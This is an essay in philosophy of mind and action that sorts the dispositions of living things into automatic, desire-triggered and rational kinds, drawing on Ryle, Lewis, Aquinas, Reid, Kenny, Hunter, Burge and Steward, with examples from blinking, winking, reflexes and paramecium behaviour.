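# Automatic, desire-triggered and rational dispositions, and the difference between choosing and responding

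## Dispositions, abilities and the will

A disposition is a property of a thing because of which it would do or undergo something characteristic in suitable conditions. The standard example is fragility. A fragile glass would break if someone dropped it, and it is fragile even while it sits intact on a shelf. Living things have dispositions too, and many also have a will, the capacity to want things, to decide, and to act accordingly. Philosophers can therefore sort the dispositions of living things by how they relate to the will. Some operate regardless of what the creature wants, some because it wants something, and some because it has chosen to act for a reason.

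Closing an eye can manifest an automatic, a desire-triggered or a rational disposition. An optician blows a puff of air at a woman's eye and the lid snaps shut. Later, facing a low sun, she wants relief from the glare and lets her eyes close. At dinner she tells a tall story and winks at a friend who knows it is untrue.

These closings differ in what they depend on, which we can find out by changing something about the woman and asking whether the lid would still have come down. If she badly wants to keep her eye open for the optician, it shuts anyway. If, facing the sun, she cares more about seeing her daughter cross the finishing line, her eyes stay open, though the light is as strong as before. In the case of the wink, she may want as much as ever to let her friend in on the joke and still keep a straight face, because she notices her host watching and takes this as a reason against winking.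 (Philosophers dispute whether that is anything more than one desire outweighing another.) In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) uses a similar test. He imagines a yachtsman out at sea and asks whether a coastguard's warning would have kept him at home. If he would have gone out regardless, then the wind and tide carried him.

In the glare example, the woman closes her eyes slowly and could have put off closing them. *Real-Time Eyeblink Detector and Eye State Classifier for Virtual Reality (VR) Headsets* lists strong light, puffs of air and loud sounds among the triggers of reflex blinks, so a sudden flash could shut her eyes regardless of her wishes.

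How a movement looks is a poor guide to whether it was chosen. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973) retells Ryle's story of two boys who each rapidly contract the right eyelid. One has a twitch and the other is signalling to a fellow conspirator, but a camera would record the same movement in both. A third boy makes the movement to mock the winker. If he practises first in front of a mirror, he is rehearsing and not yet mocking anybody. On Ryle's account, the winker performs one action, not two, because contracting an eyelid on purpose is winking where people share a code in which that counts as a signal.

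Ryle also held that an intentional frown and an involuntary one could be "photographically as similar as you please". A study of eyelids supports this for some blinks but not others. Kim, Shirriff and colleagues (2025), in *Human eyelid behavior is driven by segmental neural control*, put fine-wire electrodes into the ring-shaped muscle around the eye in eight volunteers and tracked reflective markers along the edge of the lid at 400 frames a second. Reflex blinks, provoked by an air puff from outside the volunteer's field of view, were clearly different from the others. The muscle along the lid margin fired almost all at once, within about 10 milliseconds, and harder than when people squeezed their eyes shut as hard as they could. But the researchers found no significant difference in lid movement or muscle activity between blinks that volunteers made on cue at a tone and blinks they made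 without noticing while watching a video.

The experiment had only eight participants, so it could have missed a modest difference, and none of them winked. Still, a movement that someone makes on purpose seems able to be physically very similar to one that she doesn't know she is making. Where electrodes do show a difference in the reflex, that difference is only a symptom of the movement being involuntary. If the woman learned to imitate a reflex blink perfectly and did it for a bet, she would be acting voluntarily, because she would not have done it without the bet.

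### Stimulus, manifestation and the conditional analysis

A disposition's manifestation is the event in which it shows itself, as fragility does in breaking. The stimulus is the condition that sets off the manifestation. According to Mumford's *Dispositions* (1998), the general criterion for a disposition is that its manifestation need not be actual, so something can be disposed to break even though it is not broken now.

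Everyday words for dispositions mostly leave the stimulus unstated. This matters little for "soluble", but it is harder to say which stimuli count for "fragile". Striking surely does, but twisting and shaking are less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) therefore separates conventional dispositions, such as fragility, from canonical ones, whose descriptions name both stimulus and manifestation, such as the disposition to break when struck. The blink reflex is easy to describe this way (the lid closes when air hits the eye), but a character trait is not. Ryle's example is the pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*. Jane Austen had to show it through actions, words, thoughts and feelings in many situations, because no one type of reaction to one type of situation makes it up. Ryle called dispositions like brittleness "single-track" and thought that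 most of the interesting dispositions of people are not single-track.

For canonical dispositions there is an obvious analysis, which philosophers call the simple conditional analysis:

> x is disposed to M when S if and only if x would M if S occurred.

Here M stands for the manifestation and S for the stimulus. The word "would" is needed because in elementary logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a stone that never touches water satisfies "if it is in water, it dissolves". In the 1920s and 1930s, Rudolf Carnap tried to make do with conditionals of that kind. He settled for a rule that applies only to things that somebody has actually put into water, which leaves open whether a dry lump of sugar is soluble. The subjunctive "would" covers the dry lump as well.

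Two kinds of case challenge the analysis. In the first, someone packs a fragile glass in padding because it is disposed to break when struck. Most people would say the packed glass still has that disposition, but it would not break if something struck it now, because the padding masks the disposition.

The other case, from C. B. Martin, concerns an electrical wire. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. In Martin's case, a live wire is attached to a device that detects a conductor at the moment of contact and instantly makes the wire dead. The wire is live while nothing touches it, but if a conductor touched it, no current would flow. Philosophers call such a disposition "finkish" because the event that should trigger it removes it instead. The packed glass, by contrast, keeps its disposition throughout the blow, and the padding interrupts the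 process that would have led to breakage.

Because of this difference, a repair can work for the wire and still fail for the glass. David Lewis proposed in 1997 that x is disposed to M when S if and only if x has some intrinsic property B (a property that belongs to the thing itself, whatever its surroundings) such that, if S occurred and x kept B for long enough, S and B would together cause x to M. The wire meets this condition because its free electrons can serve as B, and if it kept them through the contact it would conduct. The proposal fails for the glass, which keeps its molecular structure but doesn't break because the padding absorbs the blow.

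Other philosophers defend the simple analysis as it stands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when something strikes it. They say it is disposed to break when something strikes it *in the absence of padding*, and the matching conditional is true. The reply is consistent, but its drawback is that a glass would lose a disposition when it went into the box and regain it when it came out, even though the glass itself hadn't changed.

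That consequence seems unacceptable for living things. If a nurse holds a patient's eyelids open, a puff of air will not close them, but nobody would infer that the patient has lost the blink reflex. It seems better to treat the conditional as good evidence for a disposition in ordinary circumstances and to keep the words "in suitable conditions" in the definition, even though we must then spell out case by case which conditions are suitable.

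### Abilities, opportunities and habits

An ability is a power to do something that its possessor can use or leave unused, unlike a glass's fragility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) sets two conditions on abilities: the bearer must be an agent, and the power must relate the agent to an action. So the power to speak French is an ability, but the power to understand it is not, since understanding a sentence is not typically an action. Although the woman is an agent, her blink reflex is not an ability either, because the blink at the optician's is not something she does in the relevant sense. Her power to wink meets both conditions. She can also hold the wink back, and on one old view the most important powers are those to act or refrain.

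According to the best-known analysis of ability, a person has the ability to A if and only if she would A if she tried to A. This has the same form as the simple analysis of dispositions, with trying as the stimulus. Some philosophers conclude that abilities are dispositions whose stimulus is an exercise of the will. One difficulty is that a person may be unable to try. A man might be so terrified of snakes, for example, that he cannot bring himself even to try to pick one up. Perhaps he would succeed if he tried, but it still seems wrong to say without qualification that he can do it.

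Having an ability is different from having the opportunity to use it. A trained tennis player who is miles from the nearest court, with no racquet or ball, has the ability to serve but lacks the opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the ability she still has a general ability. When she stands at the service line with a ball and racquet, she also has a specific ability, because she has everything she needs to serve. A lack of opportunity is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. Ryle points out that nobody withdraws the claim that a man knows French because he fails to answer sensibly in French while asleep, drunk or in a panic.

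A habit is an acquired disposition to do something regularly in certain circumstances. A habitual smoker need not be smoking now. Ryle describes him as prone to smoke when he is not eating, sleeping, lecturing or attending a funeral, and has not just put his pipe down. His neighbour, who could fill and light a pipe but never does, has the ability to smoke but not the habit.

Ryle also separated habits from skills. People acquire habits by drill, which is repetition, and each habitual performance is a replica of the ones before it, like an adult's steps along a pavement. Skills take training, and someone exercising a skill goes on learning. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests his footholds, stays ready for emergencies and abandons whatever doesn't work. But Ryle's contrast can make habits sound more mechanical than they are. The smoker in his own example doesn't smoke at funerals,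 so the habit responds to circumstances, and the smoker's desires may well override it.

### Wanting, deciding and acting voluntarily

To want something is, at least in part, to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, considers a man who believes that his boss is coming to dinner, and spells out the belief with conditionals like this one: if he wants to please his boss, and knows that the boss likes Scotch and that there is none in the house, he will buy some. The man needs both the desire to please and the belief about dinner to be led to buy the Scotch, so nobody can infer a desire from a single piece of behaviour.

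The definition includes the words "at least in part" because of another point Alston made, this one against Ryle. Ryle argued that many mental words are dispositional and concluded that the states they stand for are not inner happenings. Alston replied that this doesn't follow, because even if conditionals give the whole meaning of a word for a mental state, the state itself may also involve something going on at the time. So a desire can be both a disposition and an occurrence that its subject feels, and the definition allows for this.

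A decision settles the question of what to do. In the fullest case, a person is in doubt, considers alternatives and chooses one. An intention is the state of being set on a course of action, and deciding is only one way of coming to have it. Someone who reaches out to answer a ringing telephone intends to answer it, usually without having considered whether to. Ryle observed that most voluntary actions do not come out of indecision. A decision also does not guarantee the action, since a man may decide to go to the dentist, steel himself, and still stay at home.

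"Voluntary" is the most ambiguous of these words. It can distinguish what a person does from what happens to her, as when one yachtsman sails out and the tide carries another. It can also distinguish among the things she does, since a person who frowns without noticing isn't forced to frown but doesn't frown on purpose either. Ryle adds that a laugh can be voluntary, in that the person could have helped it, without being intentional, whereas a sneeze is neither. A broad sense is more useful for sorting dispositions. In this sense, a creature acts voluntarily when what it does depends on what it wants, whether or not it has decided anything. The woman who closes her eyes against the sun therefore acts voluntarily, even if she never considered whether to close them.

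None of this requires the will to be a separate faculty of the mind. Ryle attacked the theory that it is one. On that theory, a bodily movement is voluntary because an inner act, a volition, causes it. Ryle asked whether the volition that causes a man to pull a trigger is itself voluntary. If the man could not help having it, it seems absurd to call the pulling voluntary. If he could, then by the theory an earlier volition must have caused it, and so on without end.

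The argument works well against anyone who explains voluntary movements by voluntary inner acts. It has much less force against the modest view that a movement is voluntary when it depends in the right way on what the person wants. A thirsty woman drinks voluntarily even though she did not choose to be thirsty. The modest view does need an account of "in the right way", and the cases have no sharp boundaries between them. Ryle doubted that anyone could name the birthday on which a child stops answering the dinner bell as a dog does and starts to come for reasons. He compared this to the difficulty of saying exactly where a suburb ends and the country begins.

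## Three kinds of disposition and their predecessors in Aquinas and Reid

Automatic, desire-triggered and rational dispositions are distinct kinds, although the boundaries between them are vague. We can define each by how its manifestation relates to the subject's will.

An *automatic disposition* is a disposition of a living thing whose manifestation needs no desire to trigger it, even if a desire could sometimes block it. The disposition to breathe is an example. A man can hold his breath for a minute, but he doesn't ordinarily breathe because he wants to.

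Such a disposition is also called "merely vital". It is "vital" because only living things have it, and "merely" vital because the will plays no part in bringing about its manifestation. A person may still be aware of the manifestation and approve of it. Someone lost in the snow may notice that he is shivering and be glad of the warmth, but he would have shivered anyway.

A *desire-triggered* disposition is one that the subject manifests because it wants something. It is also called "merely volitional" because the subject doesn't weigh whether to act. Manifesting it can still take skill. For example, a cat that wants a bird may stalk it with great precision without ever considering whether to let it go.

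A *rational disposition* is one that the subject manifests in the light of what it takes to be reasons. "Takes to be" allows for mistakes, so a woman who carries an umbrella all day because she misread the forecast still acts for a reason. The definition doesn't require choice, because people believe things for reasons without being able to believe at will. "Rational" doesn't need a "merely" in front of it, since there is no further kind of disposition to exclude.

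One man's supper can supply an example of each.

| Kind | Definition | Test question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic (merely vital) | The manifestation needs no desire to set it off | Would it have happened even if he had not wanted it? | His stomach digests the soup |
| Desire-triggered (merely volitional) | The subject manifests it because it wants something, without weighing whether to act | Did it happen because he wanted something, with no thought about whether to do it? | He is hungry and reaches for the bread |
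| Rational | The subject manifests it in the light of what it takes to be reasons | Would he have acted differently if he had seen the reasons differently? | He leaves the salt alone because his doctor has warned him about it |

### Aquinas on appetite and the voluntary

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, drew a similar division among appetites in his *Summa Theologiae*. He used "appetite" for any inclination towards something suitable, so the term covers much more than desire. In New Advent's text of *Question 26. The passions of the soul in particular*, he sorts appetites by where the awareness behind them lies and by whether the subject follows that awareness freely.

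A *natural appetite* arises from an awareness in God, who made the thing, and not in the thing itself. Aquinas's example is a heavy body, which tends towards the centre because of its weight. *Sensitive appetite* arises necessarily from the subject's own awareness. Animals have it, and so do human beings, in whom it has some share of freedom because it can obey reason. *Rational appetite* follows freely from the subject's own awareness, and Aquinas reserves the word "will" for it.

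Aquinas therefore finds natural appetite in all things, living or not, including the powers by which plants live and every part of the body. On this view, a growing root and a falling stone have the same kind of appetite, because neither is aware of what it tends towards.

Aquinas uses the stone again in New Advent's text of *Question 6. The voluntary and the involuntary*. When someone throws a stone upwards, the source of the movement is outside the stone, but when the stone falls, he thinks, the source is inside it. His point does not depend on this outdated physics. For a movement to be voluntary, the thing that moves must have not only an inner source of movement but also some knowledge of the end, meaning what the movement is for. Without that knowledge, something else has aimed it at the end, as an archer aims an arrow.

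Aquinas thinks animals have knowledge of their end, but only imperfectly. A lion sees a stag coming and begins to move towards it. It perceives the thing that is its end, but it doesn't think of the stag *as* an end or grasp how charging is related to getting it. A man can do both. He can deliberate about the end and the means and then pursue the end or not, whereas the animal goes after it at once without deliberating. Aquinas concludes that animals act voluntarily only in an imperfect sense.

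Aquinas calls some animal movements voluntary, even though "voluntary" comes from *voluntas*, the Latin for "will", and he holds that creatures without reason have no will. He answers that the word can be extended to cases that resemble willing. He has grounds for extending it to the lion's charge, which has both features he requires of a voluntary movement, an inner source and some knowledge of the end, whereas the stone's fall has only the first. But he concedes that animals are not masters of what they do. A person is master of her actions because deliberation leaves her open to opposite courses, which is also why she, unlike the lion, can be praised or blamed for what she does.

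Some animals do seem to choose. *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals?*, another article of the *Summa* (in CCEL's text), includes the objection that a sheep will eat one grass and refuse another. A harder example, which goes back to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, is a dog that loses its quarry where the road divides in three. It sniffs at two roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas attributes this to sensitive appetite, and compares the orderliness of animal behaviour to that of a clock, whose movements owe their order to the clockmaker's reasoning. The comparison shows that behaviour can be orderly without reasoning in the thing that behaves, but not that the dog wasn't reasoning, since we could give the same explanation of a man who did what the dog did.

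Human desire is only partly under reason's control. In *Of The Acts Commanded By The Will*, also from the *Summa*, Aquinas says that animals have impulses to act but cannot command themselves to act, because commanding is an act of reason. People can command themselves, and their reason has some influence over their desires through the imagination. But a desire also depends on the state of the body, which reason does not command, and it can flare up before reason can prevent it. So even a person who decides carefully what to do about her anger may have had no say in becoming angry. Aquinas follows Aristotle in saying that reason governs desire as a ruler governs free people, who are not wholly under his command, and not as a master governs a slave.

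### Reid on will and judgement

Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher and critic of David Hume, published his own division in 1788. He called anything that incites a person to act a "principle of action". Reid's *The Principles of Action*, which Jonathan Bennett put into modern English in 2011, divides these into mechanical principles, which work without will or judgement, animal principles, which need will but not judgement, and rational principles, which need both.

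Reid's mechanical principles are instinct and habit, which differ only in that we are born with instincts and acquire habits. A newborn sucks and swallows perfectly, although anatomists of Reid's day counted about thirty pairs of muscles used each time it sucks. Reid argues that it doesn't know what it is doing, since it will suck a finger or a twig as readily as the nipple. Adults keep many instincts, such as breathing and blinking, which they do too often to will each time. Regaining balance is also instinctive, because a man who stumbles has no time to decide how to do it.

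Even a willed action depends on instinct. A man who wills to swallow knows nothing of the nerves and muscles involved, and they act in the right order without his willing any of it. Reid compares this to raising a weight by machinery hidden behind a curtain.

Instinct can also work against the will. Reid had seen a man try to win a bet by keeping his eyes open while someone else pretended to punch at them. The difficulty of this led Reid to think that someone can strongly resolve to resist an instinct and still fail. He allows that a voluntary effort can block a mechanical principle, and claims only that the principle takes effect by itself without such an effort. The definition of an automatic disposition therefore has to allow for blocking.

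Animal principles include appetites such as hunger, which combines an uneasy sensation with a desire to eat, and longer-lasting desires for power, esteem and knowledge. They work through the will. Reid's companion essay *The Will*, in Bennett's 2004 version, defines willing as determining to do, or not to do, something that one believes to be in one's power. A man can will only his own actions, though he can desire other things, such as his children's happiness. He can also desire without willing, as when he is thirsty and decides not to drink, or will without desiring, as when he swallows a disgusting medicine for his health.

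Willing in this sense doesn't require judgement. Reid imagines a soldier whose officers have ordered him into a gap in the enemy's fortifications. He will probably die if he goes on and will certainly die if he turns back. He goes on because he is more afraid of turning back, and Reid thinks this takes neither courage nor judgement. A hungry dog leaves meat alone for the same sort of reason when someone threatens to beat it.

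Rational principles involve judgement about what to aim at. Reid names two aims, our good on the whole and our duty. Hume had argued that reason can only discover the means to ends that our passions set. Reid replies that there are ends we could not even think of without reason. A small child judges what is good by its present desire. To form the idea of what is good for him on the whole, a person has to compare his past experience with what is likely to come, and work out which pleasures will do him more harm than good. Once he has this idea, Reid adds, his nature leads him to pursue that good.

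Hume's defenders can accept most of this. Perhaps only a reasoning creature can conceive of its good on the whole, but if it pursues that good out of desire, a desire still moves it. Reid complains that Hume reaches his conclusion by using "passion" for what everyone else calls reason. Reid may be right about how the word is used, but that doesn't settle what moves the man who takes his medicine. Reid was also inclined to think that no thinking being could have the notion of good without desiring it. If so, a rational principle involves desire as well as judgement.

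Reid has a better argument for a difference in kind. He contrasts pushing a man across a room with giving him arguments for crossing it. The harder the push, the less the movement is the man's own doing, and if he cannot resist it, he is not doing anything. But however strong the arguments are, crossing the room remains entirely his own act. Reid thinks appetite and passion are like the push. The comparison fits a craving better than a mild wish for some bread, which hardly threatens anyone's freedom. Still, it identifies a feature that any account of rational dispositions has to explain, because we don't ordinarily think a conclusive reason excuses someone in the way an overwhelming craving might.

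The test questions in the table can mislead because the same action can come from different principles. A man may eat because he is hungry, because he likes the taste, or for the sake of his health when neither hunger nor taste attracts him. Suppose he eats because he is hungry, but would have eaten anyway because his doctor told him to. If we ask whether he would have eaten without being hungry, the answer is yes, even though he ate because of hunger. Reid warns that a cause can be sufficient to produce an action without being the one that produced it. So the answers are evidence about which kind of disposition is at work, just as the simple conditional is evidence that a glass is fragile, but the questions don't define the kinds.

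### The same cases in different schemes

Some of the differences between these schemes are only about the meaning of the word "will". If the word is used broadly to include wanting, a dog that goes for its dinner has a will. Reid would agree that the dog's appetite works through its will, whereas Aquinas would say that the dog has no will and acts voluntarily only by resemblance. But both agree that the dog goes for the food because it is drawn to it, without judging whether to eat.

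They disagree more seriously about instinct. Reid marvels at bees, which build hexagonal cells as though they knew that hexagons are the best shape for convenience and strength. But he compares a bee to a child who makes good music by turning the handle of an organ. He credits the music to the skill of the man who made the organ, and likewise credits the geometry of the cells to God. So for Reid, an instinct is mechanical and does not involve the will.

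Aquinas also thinks that something else directs animals to their ends, but he gives their own perception a role. In his discussion of command, he says that natural instinct works through an animal's appetite, which moves the animal to pursue or avoid a thing as soon as it perceives the thing as fitting or unfitting. So for Aquinas, a bee that perceives a flower and flies to it acts voluntarily, though only in an imperfect sense. Reid's account of the bee is closer to what Aquinas says about the stone.

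The definitions in the table don't decide between them, because they leave open whether a bee wants anything. If perceiving something and being drawn to it amounts to wanting it, the bee's flight to the flower is desire-triggered, and otherwise it is automatic. The case for calling it automatic would be weaker if the flight depended on the bee recognising the flower. In Reid's example, by contrast, the newborn sucks a twig as readily as the nipple, so its behaviour doesn't depend on recognising food.

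Reid and Aquinas disagree in the opposite direction about a hungry man at dinner. Reid thinks that the man very often eats without using his judgement, as an ox or an infant does. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas says that a sheep flees the wolf at once out of fear, but that a human being waits for the command of the will before acting on an appetite. If Aquinas is right, adults rarely do anything *merely* because they want something.

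Reid seems closer to the truth about a man who empties a bowl of nuts while he talks and would be surprised to hear that he had decided to. Aquinas can still attribute the eating to the man's will. In question 6, Aquinas says that we can blame a shipwreck on a helmsman who has stopped steering, provided that he could and should have steered. Similarly, perhaps the man could and should have stopped eating. But that would show only that he is answerable for eating the nuts, not that he weighed anything before he ate them, so his eating can still be desire-triggered.

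Habit raises a different problem. Reid calls it mechanical because a good speaker knows what he wants to express but never thinks about the countless rules by which he arranges his words and syllables. Aquinas, following Averroes, describes a habit as something a person uses when he wills. Both descriptions fit the speaker, who makes the remark for a reason but doesn't consider each movement of his tongue. So we have to say whether we mean the remark or the movement before we classify a manifestation.

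Aquinas and Reid both deny that animals act rationally, but the philosopher David Hunter disagrees in *The Nature of Believing*. He thinks plants that send their roots deeper in a drought respond to their surroundings without knowing anything. A hungry cat that runs to her food bowl, he says, does so in the light of the fact that she is hungry, and he counts her as a rational being.

The disagreement is partly about cats and partly about what rationality requires. Hunter requires a rational being to be able to act in the light of how things are or might have been. Aquinas also requires it to grasp ends as ends and means as means, and Reid requires it to judge which ends are worth pursuing. A cat could easily meet Hunter's condition and fail Reid's. The definition of a rational disposition is unclear for the same reason, since "what it takes to be reasons" could just mean a fact that the cat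 responds to, or it could require her to understand that fact as counting in favour of running to the bowl.

### Whether a disposition can have a chosen manifestation

Some philosophers would object to the idea of a rational disposition whose manifestation the subject chooses, because they would say that such a property is an ability and that abilities are not dispositions. Anthony Kenny developed the contrast behind this objection in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), where he took up Aristotle's division between natural and rational powers. Dry wood has the power to burn, and it burns if someone puts it on a hot fire with plenty of air. A woman who can speak French may hear a question in French, have every opportunity to answer, and still say nothing. She keeps the ability, and nothing has masked it.

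The objection is that an ability is not a disposition, because something with a disposition shows it when the stimulus occurs in suitable conditions, while someone with an ability can have everything she needs to use it and not use it. Barbara Vetter and Romy Jaster reach a related conclusion in *Dispositional Accounts of Abilities* (2017). They examine several attempts to define abilities as dispositions and argue that differences of principle between the two count against all of these attempts.

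Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin, among others, treat abilities as dispositions whose stimulus is trying. On their view, the silent woman is not a counterexample, because she didn't try to speak. The stimulus never occurred, so her silence doesn't count against the disposition, just as a glass sitting safely on a shelf can still be fragile.

The reply answers the objection as stated, but it makes the choice part of the stimulus. Once the woman tries to speak, the French comes out much as the glass breaks. This explains how a disposition can take effect after a choice, but not how someone can manifest a disposition by choice.

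A defender could add that trying is itself the manifestation of another disposition, a disposition to try when one sees good enough reasons. But the original objection returns, because the woman might see the reasons and still not try. The defender could reply that dispositions need not guarantee their manifestations, since a radioactive atom is disposed to decay but may last for centuries. This helps only a little, because the objection is about holding back, and an atom that hasn't decayed hasn't held back from decaying.

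It seems better to grant Kenny his point about abilities but deny that every rational disposition has to be an ability. An honest woman and a confidence trickster are both able to tell the truth, but only she is disposed to, so her honesty must be something more than the ability they share. Yet she may choose to tell the truth every time she does so.

Reid similarly distinguishes practical skills, which only make an action easier, from habits that also incline someone to act. The habits he gives as examples operate without the will, but the distinction applies just as well to honesty.

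This answer raises a problem of its own. Honesty is only a disposition if some feature of the woman makes it true that she would tell the truth in situations she has never faced. If this feature settles what she will do, a critic will ask what is left for her to choose, and if it doesn't, he will say that "honest" only summarises her record so far. One could reply that the feature settles what she will do by making her see certain considerations as reasons, and that choosing normally works this way. That may or may not be a satisfactory account of choice, but calling honesty a disposition is at least not a simple confusion of tendencies with abilities.

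Hunter imagines a woman named Tamar who walks to Covent Garden because there is a Tube station there. Her capacity to walk did not depend on what she believed about the Underground. According to Hunter, the manifestation of her belief is the fact that she walks there *for that reason*, rather than the walking itself. He concludes from this that believing is not a disposition. In his view, coming to believe something is like arriving in London, which gives Tamar the opportunity to walk along Regent Street but no new power to walk.

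One can accept his point about Tamar without going as far as he does. Perhaps acting for a reason is itself a manifestation, though one that we can't identify from the movement alone. This would suit rational dispositions well. A wink and a twitch can look the same on film, but if the manifestation of the woman's disposition is winking *to let her friend in on the joke*, then a twitch doesn't manifest it.

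### Nesting

The word "merely" suggests that the kinds are nested, so that every rational disposition is also volitional and every volitional one is also vital. If some dispositions are merely vital, others are presumably vital and something more, and if some are merely volitional, others are presumably both volitional and rational.

Aquinas and Reid both describe a creature moved at several levels. In CCEL's text of the first part of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that each power of the soul has a natural appetite for what suits it, as sight has for its objects. Above these is the animal appetite, by which the animal desires what suits it as a whole. He thinks the will also has a natural inclination, because people cannot help wanting happiness and choose only the means to it. Reid says that a human being begins in a state much like a plant's, rises to the animal level and then to rational life,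 and is still moved by principles from all three levels.

A creature can have all three kinds of disposition without one kind being a subtype of another, just as a man can be both a father and a dentist without all dentists being fathers. Reid's principles often compete, as when hunger draws someone towards food that he judges he ought not to eat. Swallowing on purpose sets off an instinctive sequence of muscle movements, so the instinct is part of the action, but that doesn't make the decision to swallow a kind of instinct.

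Reid says that a patient can will to drink a disgusting medicine without desiring to. If wanting something means feeling drawn to it, the patient's action is rational but not volitional, so the kinds of disposition are not nested. One could object that he must want to drink it, since he wants to be well and knows that the medicine will help. But if we infer the want from the fact that he acts for a reason, rational actions are volitional by definition, and we learn nothing about the patient. To find out whether the kinds are nested, we need cases where we can tell what a subject wants without first assuming why it acted.

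## Automatic dispositions: responses that need no desire

Salt dissolves in water, a seedling bends towards the light, and a pupil contracts when a torch is shone at it. None of these responses needs a desire to trigger it. But salt isn't alive, so we can call only the seedling's and the pupil's dispositions automatic, or merely vital. This leaves open whether being alive makes any difference to the response itself.

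Biological dispositions differ from those of nonliving things in complexity at most by degree. Hüttemann and Kaiser, in *Potentiality in the Sciences*, emphasise how many conditions biological dispositions depend on. For a chain of amino acids to fold into a working protein, for example, the cell needs the right acidity, salt concentration and temperature, and in most cases other molecules must guide the folding. But the dispositions of nonliving things have conditions too. Salt won't dissolve in water that already holds as much salt as it can, and a thunderstorm needs a complicated set of conditions.

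A more promising proposal is that vital responses have a function. The seedling's bending gets it more light, and the pupil's contraction limits how much light reaches the retina. Because these responses do something for the organism, they can also go wrong. Doctors check whether pupils contract in torchlight because a pupil that stays wide may mean something is wrong with the patient, whereas nothing is wrong with salt that fails to dissolve in saturated water. A response can go wrong even when its mechanism is working properly, as when some people sneeze on stepping into bright sunshine, although they have nothing in their noses to expel.

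An effect of a disposition is usually counted as its function only if it helps to explain why creatures have the disposition. For example, animals whose pupils contracted in strong light presumably saw better or kept their eyes healthier, and so left more descendants with pupils like theirs. A man's hiccups might frighten off a burglar, but that isn't their function, because it doesn't help to explain why people hiccup. By this standard, a new response has no function in the first animal to have it, however useful it is.

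A thermostat also has a function and can also go wrong, but its function is to keep people comfortable, and it does not benefit from a warm room. A vital response differs because it serves the organism that has it. This criterion also excludes some of what happens to living things. A cat that falls off a roof accelerates as a brick would, and the fall serves no function, but twisting in the air to land on its feet does.

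Hiccups are harder to classify. They may have no function, but it would be odd to group them with the cat's acceleration. It seems better to say that the function belongs to the system, here the respiratory system, and that a hiccup is a malfunction of it. Function is then a good mark of vital responses, though we can't expect every one of them to have a function.

### From stimulus to movement

To trigger the knee jerk, a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, which stretches the large muscle at the front of the thigh. Nerve endings in the muscle respond by sending signals to the spinal cord, where the incoming nerve fibres connect directly with motor neurons, the cells that carry signals back to the same muscle.

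The next step depends on two proteins, myosin and actin. Hüttemann and Kaiser explain that these form thick and thin filaments inside the muscle fibre, and that a third protein stops them from binding to each other while the muscle is at rest. The signal from the motor neuron lifts this block. Myosin then binds to actin, the filaments slide past each other, the muscle shortens, and the leg kicks.

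No step in this sequence requires the brain, let alone a desire. The patient feels the tap, but she would kick whether she wanted to or not. The kick is useless to her, but when she is standing and her knee starts to buckle, the buckling stretches the same muscle and the reflex helps to straighten her leg.

If she kicks a ball on purpose, the last part of the sequence is the same. A motor neuron fires and the filaments slide, so the muscle fibres manifest the same disposition to contract. The kicks differ in what made the motor neuron fire. Because a muscle fibre contracts when it receives a signal, wherever the signal came from, we have to apply the distinction between automatic and desire-triggered dispositions to the whole person.

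### Acting without wanting

The patient's kick happens to her, but some responses look more like things a creature does, even when the creature seems too simple to want anything. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. Tyler Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, counts this swimming as "primitive agency", which does not require beliefs or desires.

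On Burge's account, which Pollon (2019) sets out in detail in *Agency in the Natural World*, a primitive action is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that typically serves a function and comes from the organism's central capacities, not merely from one of its parts. A paramecium acts when it rotates so that its mouth faces some food, but not when its gullet expands, because then only a part of it is at work. Burge also excludes some behaviour of whole animals, such as shivering, sneezing and a deer's freezing in the headlights, because he thinks central capacities don't normally produce it. He doesn't think plants behave at all, so he wouldn't count the seedling's bending as an action either.

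Many people would object that this stretches the word "act". In *Animal Agency*, Helen Steward (2009) doesn't discuss this account, but she gives reasons to think that a paramecium performs no acts. In her view, an agent can move its body, has some kind of subjective point of view, and has at least simple states such as wanting, trying or perceiving. It also settles for itself how some of its movements go. Steward grants that a paramecium under a microscope may look like an agent. But once we learn that a few simple equations govern its movement, she says, we have no reason to think that anything like a desire is involved in addition to its body and the forces that move it.

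The simplicity of the equations is weaker evidence than she suggests, because a few equations might also describe how thirsty cattle approach a trough, even though the cattle want water. Her better point is that chemistry seems to explain everything the paramecium does, leaving nothing for a desire to explain. She recognises that somebody could say the same about human beings, who also run on chemistry. She replies that as organisms become more complex, we find more and more behaviour that we can understand only by treating them as agents. That may be right, but it doesn't tell us where agency begins.

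The disagreement may only be about the word "agent". In his lecture slides *Question Session 06*, Stephen Butterfill asks whether the two verdicts on the paramecium are incompatible or simply about different things. He compares "agent" to "red", which stands for quite different colours when we talk about hair, wine and cabbage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes a very broad sense of agency, in which anything that causes a change acts on something, from a much narrower one, in which only intentional actions count.

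We don't have to choose between these views to sort dispositions. Both philosophers could accept that a paramecium wants nothing, in which case its swimming is automatic, whether or not we call it an action. A disagreement about whether something like a desire guides the swimming would matter, because it would affect how we classify it.

Pollon objects instead that Burge can't draw his own line between actions and mere behaviour. In larger animals, actions are supposed to be roughly what the central nervous system controls. But the brain controls shivering, coughing and sneezing, and even the knee jerk passes through the spinal cord, which is part of the central nervous system. In a paramecium, the obvious counterpart is the nucleus, which helps to regulate nearly everything the cell does. So on this test, almost all behaviour is action.

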